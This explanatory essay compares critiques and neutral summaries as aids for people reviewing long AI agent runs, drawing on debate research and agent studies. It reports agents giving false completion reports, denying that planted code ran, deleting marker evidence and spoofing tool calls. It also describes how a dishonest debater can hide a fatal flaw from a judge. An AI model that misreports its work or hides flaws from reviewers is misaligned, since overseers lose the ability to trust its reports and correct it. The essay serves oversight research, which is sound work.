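# Critiques versus neutral summaries as aids for reviewing long AI work

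## Two kinds of aid for reviewing long AI work

AI systems now produce work that takes a person hours or days to check, such as long research reports, large software changes, and data analyses made up of hundreds of small operations. The reviewer, who must accept, reject or grade this work, can try to read all of it or rely on a shorter text that an AI model has written to help with the review.

That shorter text usually takes one of two forms. A neutral summary briefly describes what a document contains or what an AI system did, and its author is not asked to judge the work. A critique lists suspected flaws, weak steps and unverified claims, ideally with the location of each. The same model can write both, and both can be brief and accurate, but they differ in the task the model was given.

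Much of the work that needs review comes from AI agents, which are AI models that act on a computer with little supervision, for example by running code, opening files or searching the web. An agent run is the full sequence of steps, tool calls (commands to other programs) and outputs that an agent produces during a task. The reviewer sees a record of the run, called the trace, and usually also a final report in which the agent describes what it did and found.

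### Why reviewers need an aid

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its software developers to double their output with AI. The volume of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company kept pace by letting part of the work bypass human review rather than by reviewing faster.

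*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and 2,590 survey responses. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty in keeping up with the volume of changes. This is a correlation among self-reports, and it combines uses as different as writing review comments, understanding a change and deciding where to look first. We therefore can't tell whether summaries failed to help, or critiques, or neither. Some 71% of developers agreed that their reviewing had moved towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 56% that they now spend more effort checking whether a change solves the right problem, which is hard to do from a few lines of code.

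Agent runs can be longer than reviewers want to read. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) defines a run as an ordered series of steps, each with a thought, an action and its result. Its runs average 28 steps on software tasks, 33 on command-line tasks and 10 on science tasks, and the longest reach 200. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), where agents operate desktop applications, the median run has 121 steps and the longest 358. One coding session in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) took the agent more than 1,000 steps, and the user made 332 tool calls to inspect the agent's work. An early error can also spread through many later steps that depend on it, and the end of the run may still look tidy.

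An investigation published in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is an extreme case. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to work out how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were never supposed to have. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and gave most of the reading to other AI agents. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself long AI work that needed review. The investigators found it hard to spot-check, and it often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR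 still judged that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without the agents' help.

### Where the two aids come from

Both aids come from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too long or too hard to judge directly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 model to summarize whole books, mostly fiction. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarized every passage, then summarized the joined summaries, and repeated this until only one summary remained. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* traces *Romeo and Juliet* through the process, from 25,433 words to 5,809, then 692, then 116. The process was meant to reduce the time labelers (paid raters) needed for each judgment. A labeler took over 12 hours on average to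 read a full book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as a single task within the process, which required reading only a passage or the summaries being combined. A year later, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), also at OpenAI, trained models to write critiques of short summaries and found that people noticed more flaws when they had the critiques. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes both projects as part of an effort to build assistants that help people evaluate difficult work, and cites the chapter summaries as an earlier example.

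### An invented example

Suppose a city wants to know whether its job-training programme raised people's earnings. It gives an AI agent the records of 10,000 applicants, half of whom got a place in the programme. The agent works through 200 steps of data analysis and hands over a 30-page report concluding that the programme raised yearly earnings by $2,000.

At step 143 the agent deletes every row in which the outcome, earnings, is blank. The deletion is one line of code, and the final report doesn't mention it. But a blank in this dataset means that the person earned nothing that year, so the agent has removed 2,000 people without earnings, 1,500 of whom were in the programme. Among the people who remain, programme members earn $24,000 on average and the others $22,000. If the missing people are included with earnings of zero, the averages are $16,800 and $19,800, and the programme seems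 to have lowered its members' earnings by $3,000 a year. All 57 steps after step 143 use the wrong table.

All of this is plausible, though 200 steps is long for a data analysis. The AI analysts in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) decide for themselves how to handle missing data, in runs of up to 250 messages that end in a narrative report. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a case from Bertran and colleagues in which a single decision that the researchers' list of analytical choices did not cover shifted the conclusion.

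Suppose that the reviewer is a statistician with an hour to spare, and that she receives this neutral summary:

> The agent analysed records of 10,000 applicants to a job-training programme, half of whom got a place. It merged two earnings files, cleaned the merged data and compared the two groups' average earnings after one year. It then ran a regression adjusting for age, education and home district. The agent concludes in its 30-page report that the programme raised yearly earnings by about $2,000.

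Every sentence of this is true. Step 143 is even in there, in a way, somewhere inside the words "cleaned the merged data".

Wu and colleagues found similar losses when summarizing novels. Their instructions asked labelers for coverage (nothing important missing), accuracy and coherence, but the model's summaries still often left out important details. Small hints of love or resentment scattered through a book could each be too minor for a chapter summary, even when together they formed a main theme. Errors in lower-level summaries also carried over into higher-level ones. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model, which was given only that passage, summarized it as a marriage proposal. Some of this is dated, since GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time and current models take in far more. But a four-sentence summary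 of 200 steps still has to omit details, whichever model writes it, and somebody or something has to choose which ones.

Now suppose that the statistician receives a critique instead:

1. Page 3: the text gives the applicants' average age as 34, but the table on page 6 gives 36.
2. Step 61: the agent merged the earnings files by name and birth date without a check for duplicates.
3. Page 12: the vertical axis of the earnings chart starts at $20,000, so the gap looks larger than it is.
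4. Step 143: the agent deleted all rows with blank earnings, about 2,000 people. The report does not mention this, and it could change the main result.
5. Page 19: the regression leaves out the applicants' home district.
6. Page 27: the claim that local employers value the programme's certificate has no source.

With this list she has a good chance of catching the error. But whoever invents an example chooses what the critique says, so this one only illustrates the terms and isn't evidence that critiques work better. A critic model, which is an AI model trained or prompted to write critiques, can miss step 143, and a neutral summary can happen to include it.

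### Flaws, false alarms and how to count them

The deleted rows are a decisive flaw, a mistake that should change the reviewer's verdict on the whole work. Items 1, 3 and 6 are minor flaws, real faults that should not change the verdict. Items 2 and 5 are false alarms because they describe no real fault. The agent did check for duplicates, three steps after the merge, and the regression does include home district, as the neutral summary mentions.

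A decisive flaw is not quite the same as a severe one. Saunders and colleagues asked their labelers to limit each critique to one specific problem and grade it Minor, Medium, Major or Critical, with each grade about twice as severe as the one below. This scale is useful for sorting a list of flaws, but whether a flaw is decisive depends on what the reviewer has to decide. If the city had only wanted to know how many people applied, the deletion at step 143 would not have been decisive.

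Two measures describe how good a critique is. Precision is the share of the listed items that are real flaws, here four out of six, or 67%. Recall is the share of the real flaws that an aid or a reviewer finds. If the report has one more real flaw, a table in the appendix with the wrong unit, and the critique misses it, recall is four out of five, or 80%.

If the critique listed the faulty appendix table instead of item 4, its precision would still be 67% and its recall 80%, but it would be almost useless to the statistician, who would correct a few minor flaws and approve a report whose conclusion is backwards. Overall recall can therefore be high while recall on decisive flaws is zero, so anyone comparing critiques needs both numbers.

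A neutral summary has no precision in this sense, since it lists no suspected flaws. To compare it with a critique, researchers have to look at which flaws reviewers find and what verdicts they reach with each aid. That requires knowing the flaws beforehand, and nobody has a complete list for ordinary work. Researchers often plant errors in the work so that they can score detection against a known answer.

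Reviewers can also do worse with an aid than without one if they over-rely on it, meaning they follow it where it is wrong. If the statistician trusts item 5 and spends her hour on a regression that needs no correction, she may never reach step 143, which she might have found without the aid.

### Who wrote the aid

The agent that did the work can write either a neutral summary or a critique of it, and so can a separate model. People often confuse the type of aid with who wrote it, perhaps because the most familiar neutral summary is the agent's own final report, while "critique" suggests an outside reader.

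| | Author: the agent itself | Author: a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | A final report, or a recap of the run | A summary of the trace by a model that took no part in the run |
| **Error-seeking** | A self-critique, in which the agent lists the weak points of its own work | A list of suspected flaws from a critic model |

It matters who writes the aid, because an agent that treated the deletion as routine at step 143 will probably treat it as routine in its final report. Final reports can be inaccurate in other ways too. Still, a model can search its own work for errors. In part of the study by Saunders and colleagues, the same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques of them.

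Nor does a separate author guarantee a critical eye. The agents that read transcripts for METR had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, yet they often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocuous description, and the write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. (How separate these readers were is debatable. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind roughly 5% of the agents involved in the attack.)

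If reviewers catch more flaws with a critic model's list than with an agent's final report, the gain may come from the search for errors or simply from a second reader, and the result will not show which. In a cleaner test, one model would write both a neutral summary and a critique from the same trace. One group of experts would get the summary and another the critique, and the experimenters would count how many in each group catch the decisive flaw. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares the two aids with experts reviewing the same long work, even with a different author for each aid. The evidence consists of studies of each aid on its own and a few experiments that vary the format of AI help.

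## Why pointing at a flaw differs from describing the work

Item 4 of the invented critique gives the statistician something she can check. She opens step 143, sees the line of code that deletes the blank rows, and looks up what a blank means in the city's records. After a few minutes she can reject the report's conclusion. She doesn't have to read the other 199 steps first, because nothing in them could fix a comparison that leaves out 2,000 people.

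She has no such shortcut if she wants to accept the report. To know that it contains no decisive flaw she would have to know something about every step, and a four-sentence summary can't tell her that. The summary would have been just as true if the agent had handled the blanks correctly, since "cleaned the merged data" fits both runs. A short text can of course assert that all 200 steps are fine, but then she has to trust whoever wrote it. (Fully formal proofs are an exception, because a computer can check every line. Few reports on job-training programmes come with one.)

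Saunders and colleagues rely on this asymmetry when they observe that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) more cautiously hypothesize in *FindTheFlaws* that in many domains people may find it easier to identify flaws in incorrect statements than to verify correct ones directly. They suspect the advantage may shrink as questions get harder.

### The debate argument

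The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't judge unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge the results of others that they can't demonstrate, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. When an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice, the paper suggests training a system to point out flaws as well as to give answers. But a critique can itself be mistaken, so there has to be a way to reply to it, and to reply to the reply. This leads to a debate that starts with an answer and a critique of it, in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a human judge picks the winner.

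In the paper's vacation example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have rejected Bali for a bad reason. The statistician likewise sees only the objection in item 2 of her critique, which alleges that the agent merged two files without checking for duplicates. The reply is that the check happens at step 64, but a one-shot critique has no opponent to say so, so she has to find it herself.

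The paper also states the argument in terms of computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. Let q be a question, x an answer, y an objection, and H a quick check that a person can carry out, with H = 1 if the answer passes. If people judge answers directly, the AI needs an answer that passes the check:

∃x. H(q, x)

If an opponent may object once, the AI needs an answer that passes whatever the objection is:

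∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y)

A reviewer already has the work, x. To reject it, she needs only one objection, y, for which the check fails, and that y may fit on one line. To accept it, she needs the check to succeed for every y, and nobody can show her every y. The theory avoids this problem by assuming an opponent with unlimited computing power that always raises the best objection there is. If that objection fails, all the others would have failed too. A real critic model doesn't have unlimited computing power, so when its best objection fails, that is only evidence that the work is correct.

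Longer debates can settle harder questions, because each exchange narrows the dispute. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some huge number. She gives the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice divides that half again, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In a 200-step agent run where every step follows mechanically from the one before, eight halvings would be enough to reach a single step.

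*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large code change. The AI reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the AI author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer then claims that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A person can now decide who is right by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

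All of this rests on what the 2018 paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. So a judge can reach a sound verdict from a few well-chosen fragments, and it helps if the debaters have committed to a specific claim. A critic who names step 143 has made such a commitment, whereas one who writes "the data handling raises concerns" hasn't. But the judge here was a neural network and the debaters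 couldn't fake a pixel, so the experiment is only weak evidence about human experts.

### Where the asymmetry gives out

A specific flaw is enough to reject the work only if the conclusion depends on the flawed part. In the debate game, a player can win by refuting one of the opponent's points and ignoring the rest. Irving and colleagues make an exception for arguments that add up several weak pieces of evidence, where refuting one piece may change very little. Item 3 of the critique correctly locates a truncated chart axis, but the statistician can only use it to ask for a new chart.

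Some flaws have no single location. Suppose the agent makes 40 defensible choices, about things like outliers and price indices, and each raises the estimated effect by $50, so that together they produce the whole $2,000. If a critic points at any one of them, the agent can correctly reply that the choice was reasonable. Irving and colleagues describe the same problem for simulations with random noise. A dishonest debater can pick the noise so that every step looks plausible while the final result is wildly improbable. Halving the dispute then doesn't expose the dishonesty, because no single step is a lie. The honest debater can sometimes point to a quantity that drifts in an implausible way, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a quantity always exists.

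Kovařík and Carey (2019) give a formal version in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, where the judge can take in only a limited number of facts. A debate of N rounds is guaranteed to reach the truth if the answer depends on at most N facts, but not if it depends on more. An extreme case is the question of whether an odd number of 100 switches are on, because someone who has seen 99 of them still knows nothing about the answer.

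Other flaws have an exact location but take too much work to check. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long and a debater who says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The judge doesn't know what most of the words in the lemma mean. Irving and colleagues propose continuing the debate until only a simple logical inference is in dispute, though they concede that readers will probably feel uneasy about this. Some questions may never get simpler. Saunders and colleagues give the example of climate policy, where evaluating a proposal raises hard economic questions that depend on predictions about the climate.

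A critic may also know that the work is wrong and be unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that fast tests show to be a product of smaller ones, although nobody knows which. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of the claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. (Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge. They consider their physics examples more realistic.)

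Their recipe for such arguments is to choose a sub-claim that sounds honest and would be true about half the time if the answer were wrong, build on it, and repeat. Nearly every step that a judge then checks is correct, so spot checks help little. If one step in a 200-step run is wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concludes that the opponent of such an argument can do no better than guess. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats the problem as the main known way debate can fail.

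Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by shifting the burden of proof to whoever produced the work. In their protocol, one AI, the prover, splits its argument into sub-claims, and another, the estimator, only assigns each sub-claim a probability. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and show that it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins and the judge doesn't accept the work. A human code reviewer does something similar when she suspects a bug, can't find it, and asks for more tests. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that an honest estimator can compete successfully with the prover on average, using about as much computation. However, sound arguments lose if their conclusion would flip when the probabilities of their sub-claims changed slightly. The result is a theorem, so no human reviewers took part. In an earlier version,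 the theorem's definition of stability mistakenly used conditional probabilities instead of marginal ones. The last three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error.

Omissions pose a different problem, because there may be nothing in the work to point to. When Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to mark the text that a critique referred to, critiques of inaccuracies had to point to the summary, but critiques of missing content had to point to the source passage. An agent's unreported deletion can at least be found in the trace, but a robustness test that the agent should have run and didn't appears in neither the report nor the trace. Claims about steps the agent skipped also reverse the asymmetry between confirming and refuting. "The agent never checked for duplicates" is quick to refute, since one step that does the check is enough, but to confirm it the statistician has to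 look through the whole run or trust a text search to do so.

A neutral summary may even work better than a critique for catching omissions. An expert who expects a certain test in an analysis may notice that the summary doesn't mention it, even if a critic missed the omission.

### A simple model of the two aids

The numbers below are invented because there is no direct experiment to draw on. They show which quantities matter and how much. The model assumes that the work contains one decisive flaw and calculates how likely the reviewer is to find that flaw. Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of AI oversight instead score only whether the judge reaches the right yes-or-no verdict, and a judge can reject bad work for a bad reason.

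| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Chance that the critique lists the decisive flaw | 0.70 |
| c | Chance that the reviewer confirms the flaw if it is listed | 0.85 |
| u | Chance that she finds it unlisted, while working from the list | 0.10 |
| s | Chance that the telling detail survives in the summary | 0.25 |
| d | Chance that she recognises what the detail means | 0.60 |
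| v | Chance that she finds the flaw some other way | 0.30 |

With a critique, she either confirms the flaw from the list or finds it in spite of the list:

P(catch) = r·c + (1 − r)·u = 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.625

With a summary, she either recognises the telling detail or, if the summary has lost it, finds the flaw in her own reading:

P(catch) = s·d + (1 − s)·v = 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.375

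On these assumptions the critique is clearly better. Even if the summary always kept the telling detail, the reviewer would catch the flaw only 60% of the time, because she can overlook a detail that isn't described as a problem. If she recognised the detail as often as she confirms a listed flaw, 85% of the time, the summary would match the critique once it kept the detail in 59% of cases.

But the critique's advantage depends heavily on r, the critic's recall on decisive flaws. The two aids are equally good when r is about 0.37. With r at 0.30, the critique gives 0.325 and does worse than the summary, even though the reviewer still confirms 85% of the flaws it lists. A critic that reliably finds minor flaws but rarely finds decisive ones would therefore be worse than a plain description. The advantage also depends on c. If the flaw is so hard to check that the reviewer confirms it only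 half the time, the critique gives 0.38 with r back at 0.70, which is practically a tie.

With r at 0.30, the critique loses only because u is lower than v. This assumes that a reviewer who spends her hour on somebody else's list does less searching of her own. Experiments can measure how much less. If the list didn't reduce her own searching, u would also be 0.30. The critique would then give 0.465 even with r at 0.30, and it would beat the summary whenever r exceeded about 0.14.

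### What false alarms cost and what an empty list means

False alarms are one reason u may be low. If the critique contains nine of them and each takes four minutes to dismiss, they use up 36 minutes of a one-hour review. That leaves 24 minutes for the decisive flaw, the minor ones and anything the statistician wanted to look at herself.

With a longer list, she may not reach the decisive item. If there are 20 items and each takes four minutes, she gets through 15 in an hour. If the order is random, she has a 75% chance of reaching the decisive one, so c drops from 0.85 to about 0.64. She also has no time left for her own search, and her chance of catching the flaw falls from 0.625 to about 0.45. Listing the most serious items first would avoid much of this loss, if the critic can tell which items those are.

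She may also believe a false alarm and reject sound work, which the model doesn't count. If 20 out of 100 reports have a decisive flaw, the values in the table mean she catches 12.5 of them on average with critiques and 7.5 with summaries, a gain of five. If false alarms in the critiques also led her to reject 5% of the 80 sound reports, she would lose four good reports. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the city.

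Often the critique will list no decisive flaw, and the reviewer has to decide how reassuring that is. If the critic never alleges a decisive flaw in a sound report and r is 0.70, it lists the flaw in 14 of the 20 bad reports among the same 100 and misses it in 6. That leaves 86 reports with no decisive flaw listed, of which 6 are bad, so the chance of a decisive flaw falls from 20% to about 7%. If r is 0.30, the critic misses the flaw in 14 of the 20 bad reports. That leaves 94 reports with no decisive flaw listed, and the chance falls only to about 15%.

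A summary in which she notices nothing wrong reassures her less than either. With the table's values, she would recognise a telling detail in 3 of the 20 bad reports, so 17 of the remaining 97 reports, or 17.5%, would still be bad.

When neither critic lists a decisive flaw, a reviewer can't tell the weaker critic's critique from the stronger one's. Barnes and Christiano found the same problem in debate, where an honest debater whose argument has survived every objection still has to convince the judge that an opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. A reviewer can judge how much to rely on a critic model's empty list only if somebody has measured r on similar work. A single figure may not be enough, since r can differ between kinds of flaw. A critic that lists 70% of decisive flaws overall might list almost none of those that are spread over 40 small choices. For flaws of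 that kind, an empty list would barely change the reviewer's 20%.

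## What neutral summaries of agent runs show and hide

In the simple model of the two aids, a telling detail had a one-in-four chance of appearing in a neutral summary. That number was a guess, and the real chance depends on who writes the summary and how they condense a trace into a few sentences.

### From the trace to the final report

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. A model can condense the trace in stages, as Wu and colleagues did with books. It describes single steps, then phases, then the whole run. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a workspace for researchers that shows a run at all these levels, with a card for each of the agent's turns, an overview by chapter and a closing summary.

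Summaries can lose a decisive detail at any stage. Before building Atlas, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents for research, one of whom had discovered by accident that an agent had hard-coded a sample size of 20 instead of 2,000. If a model summarizing that run describes the step as "drew a sample and ran the experiment", nobody working only from the step descriptions can recover the number. If the description keeps the number, the phase summary may still replace it with "ran three experiments". Even if the phase summary keeps it, the final account may mention only "a small sample", which is true but doesn't sound like a reason to throw out the result.

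A summarizer can also misstate what happened, and developers write prompts to prevent this. The prompt in *AgentHER* (2026) limits the model to facts that the trace's observations directly show, with no inference. The one in *GenMem* (2026) rules out invented tools, sources and calculations. Under that prompt, the model must also number the steps instead of writing a one-line abstract, identify the steps that most affected the answer, and note where the evidence is thin. It must also identify where the run probably went wrong if the answer is wrong, so the result is partly a critique. Neither prompt is meant for reviewers, since AgentHER produces training data and GenMem produces memories for later agents.

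An agent may rely on a summary of its own run when it writes its final report. When a run outgrows the text a model can take in, many systems replace the older part of the record with a summary, which leaves the agent no other record of that part. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 of these summaries from runs in which an agent used simulated apps. Of the 26,881 entries, up to 17.9% had no source in the tool outputs or an earlier summary. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers but 67.7% for open to-dos, so the summarizer mostly copied facts correctly but made up much of what remained to be done. In one run, the user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

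Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to their causes. In 29 of them, the run failed when the agent carried out a specific summary entry, and the tool outputs supported only 4 of those entries. Reviewers don't normally see these summaries, but an agent that has mistaken a guess for a fact will presumably report it to them as a fact.

Sometimes the software running an agent prints a final answer that no agent wrote. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a public collection of failed runs in which this happened in 45% of one group, after the model provider's content filter crashed the run.

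### How often agents' own accounts are wrong

*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false completion report by comparing two yes-or-no judgements: whether the agent completed the task as required, and whether it reported doing so. The report is still honest if the agent took a different route and said so.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test that doesn't depend on the quality of the work. An agent overclaims if its final report describes work that its trace shows it didn't do. The paper's test suite, OverclaimBench, has five jobs, each of which involves reviewing between 100 and 519 files and writing a one-page brief. The agents audit the security of a billing service, check an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, vet 240 files of mathematical proofs, and plan a software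 team's next few weeks from its backlog. All the files for a job fit in each model's context window, so a lack of room can't explain why an agent left files unread.

Twelve models, eight proprietary (including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and four open-weight, did each job 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched the tool records and counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file had reached the agent. Another model then compared this coverage with what the agent had told the user.

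| What happened | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Agent left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the runs, and in 80.4% of those the report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Of all 1,140 runs, 55% ended with a misleading report.

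Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted errors about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the errors were hardest to spot. But their users at least knew that somebody still had to read the remaining files. (The agents in this study were doing much the same job as a critic model. A critic's empty list is worth little if the critic skipped half the files, and its own assurance that it didn't is poor evidence.)

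These rates don't apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding, mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

In a further 1,200 runs, the agent was either required or forbidden to use subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the job. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 87% to 97%, and the share of planted errors reported rose from 50% to 70%. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports also rose, from 81% to 94%, but far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the share of all runs with misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%.

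Users also complain about false reports. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) had a model search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent departed from its user's expectations. The model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. In 679 of the failures (10.3%), the agent misrepresented its own actions, making this the fourth most common of 23 types. One user discovered that an agent had never updated one of 15 files, though it said it had. Smyth and colleagues also cite a count by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the episodes of misalignment between agent and developer.

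Both figures are shares of failures, so neither measures how many final reports are false. Mittal and colleagues warn against using the Reddit counts to estimate how common failures are. How often a type of failure appeared on Reddit barely correlated (0.03) with how many of the 73 users in a follow-up study had experienced it. Reddit posts also leave out failures that people didn't notice, and the users in the study rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice.

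A final report can also leave out something that happened. When a Python program imports a standard module, a ready-made piece of code, Python may look in the working folder first and run any file there with the same name instead. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, planted such a file and gave agents an ordinary data-processing task. The file wrote a harmless marker to disk and otherwise worked like the real module, so the task could still succeed. In 62 of 90 trials with 15 models, the agent ran the planted code.

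Only 13 of those 62 final reports mentioned the problem. Three of the 13 denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. The other 10, or 16% of all the reports, raised the issue without a false denial, which is below the simple model's rough estimate of 25%. Trial length can't be the main reason, because the median trial had just 11 steps. These results cover only one kind of problem in one test set-up, with six trials per model. A reviewer who only wants the processed data might not call the problem a decisive flaw, though anyone responsible for the computer probably would.

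### What changes when a separate model writes the summary

A separate model that reads the tool records can avoid overclaiming by counting. Smyth and colleagues measured file coverage with a program that required no judgement about the work, and a neutral summary can include a count such as "the agent opened 150 of the 240 proof files".

A separate summarizer may also find things in the trace that the agent left out of its report. In 46 of the 62 trials where the planted code ran, the agent had expressed some awareness of the risk in the trace. If a summarizer had always passed this on, 74% of the summaries would have mentioned the problem. With the other values of the simple model unchanged, a reviewer's chance of catching the flaw would rise from 0.35 with the agents' own reports to 0.52, compared with 0.625 for a critique with the assumed values. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports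 a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

But a summarizer has to recognise that a passing remark matters, and any flaws in the trace carry over into its summary. For example, the trace may lack subagents' activity. Command-line tools for agents store this activity in different ways, so Smyth and colleagues had to collect the records and add them to the main trace. A summarizer given only the main agent's trace gets the subagents' claims without the evidence for them. Smyth and colleagues quote documentation for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass such claims on to users without verifying them.

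Agents can also remove or fake evidence. In 10 of the 62 trials, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker file by the end. Yang and colleagues still knew that the code had run, because a monitor outside the agent's environment had recorded every file change. A summarizer that checked only the final state of the folder could easily conclude that nothing had happened. Smyth and colleagues also cite METR's count from the attack on Hugging Face, where at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. A summary that repeated those calls as they appear in the transcripts would misreport what the agent did.

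Even when the record is complete and honest, a model may describe what it expects to find instead of what the record contains. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof file with a planted error and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly without flagging the change and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. A summarizer that did the same would be worse than one that left the step out, because the reviewer would read a correct proof that isn't in the file.

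### What overviews do well

Reviewers also use summaries to navigate a run and to decide sooner, and there is some evidence that a good overview helps with both.

In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes with a written description) from five coding agents. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent that often structured its descriptions with headings and lists. Reviewers merged 82.6% of its pull requests, and the median time until a pull request was merged or closed was about a minute (0.02 hours). For GitHub Copilot, the figures were 43% and 13 hours.

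The study doesn't establish that the headings led to faster decisions, because it compares agents rather than different descriptions of the same change. Codex also made smaller changes, and Cursor, the agent with the second-fastest pull requests, wrote mostly plain text. A minute is barely enough time to read a description, let alone the code, so for many of these pull requests a fast decision may mean that nobody looked closely.

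Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, tested how quickly people can look up facts about a run. AgentGUI is an interface that presents a run as a colour-coded activity feed and a timeline, with separate tabs for files and commands. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and as many about another in the standard dashboard of the same agent software. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and got 93% right instead of 80%. (One participant scored only 50% with the dashboard. The other seven averaged about 84%.)

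Both interfaces showed the same categories of information, so the gain came from the layout. Participants got hints about where to look and answered questions about what the agent had done, how long each part had taken, which files it had produced and how to debug the run. A person could answer nearly all of these questions correctly even if the run's conclusion was wrong.

The study of Atlas comes closer to real review. Fourteen researchers each submitted two research goals of their own, and an agent worked on each goal for 84 minutes on average. A run produced about 170 items, mostly papers the agent had retrieved, along with hypotheses, experiments and findings. The researchers then had 20 minutes to review one run in Atlas and 20 minutes to review the other in an ordinary chat window with a document viewer.

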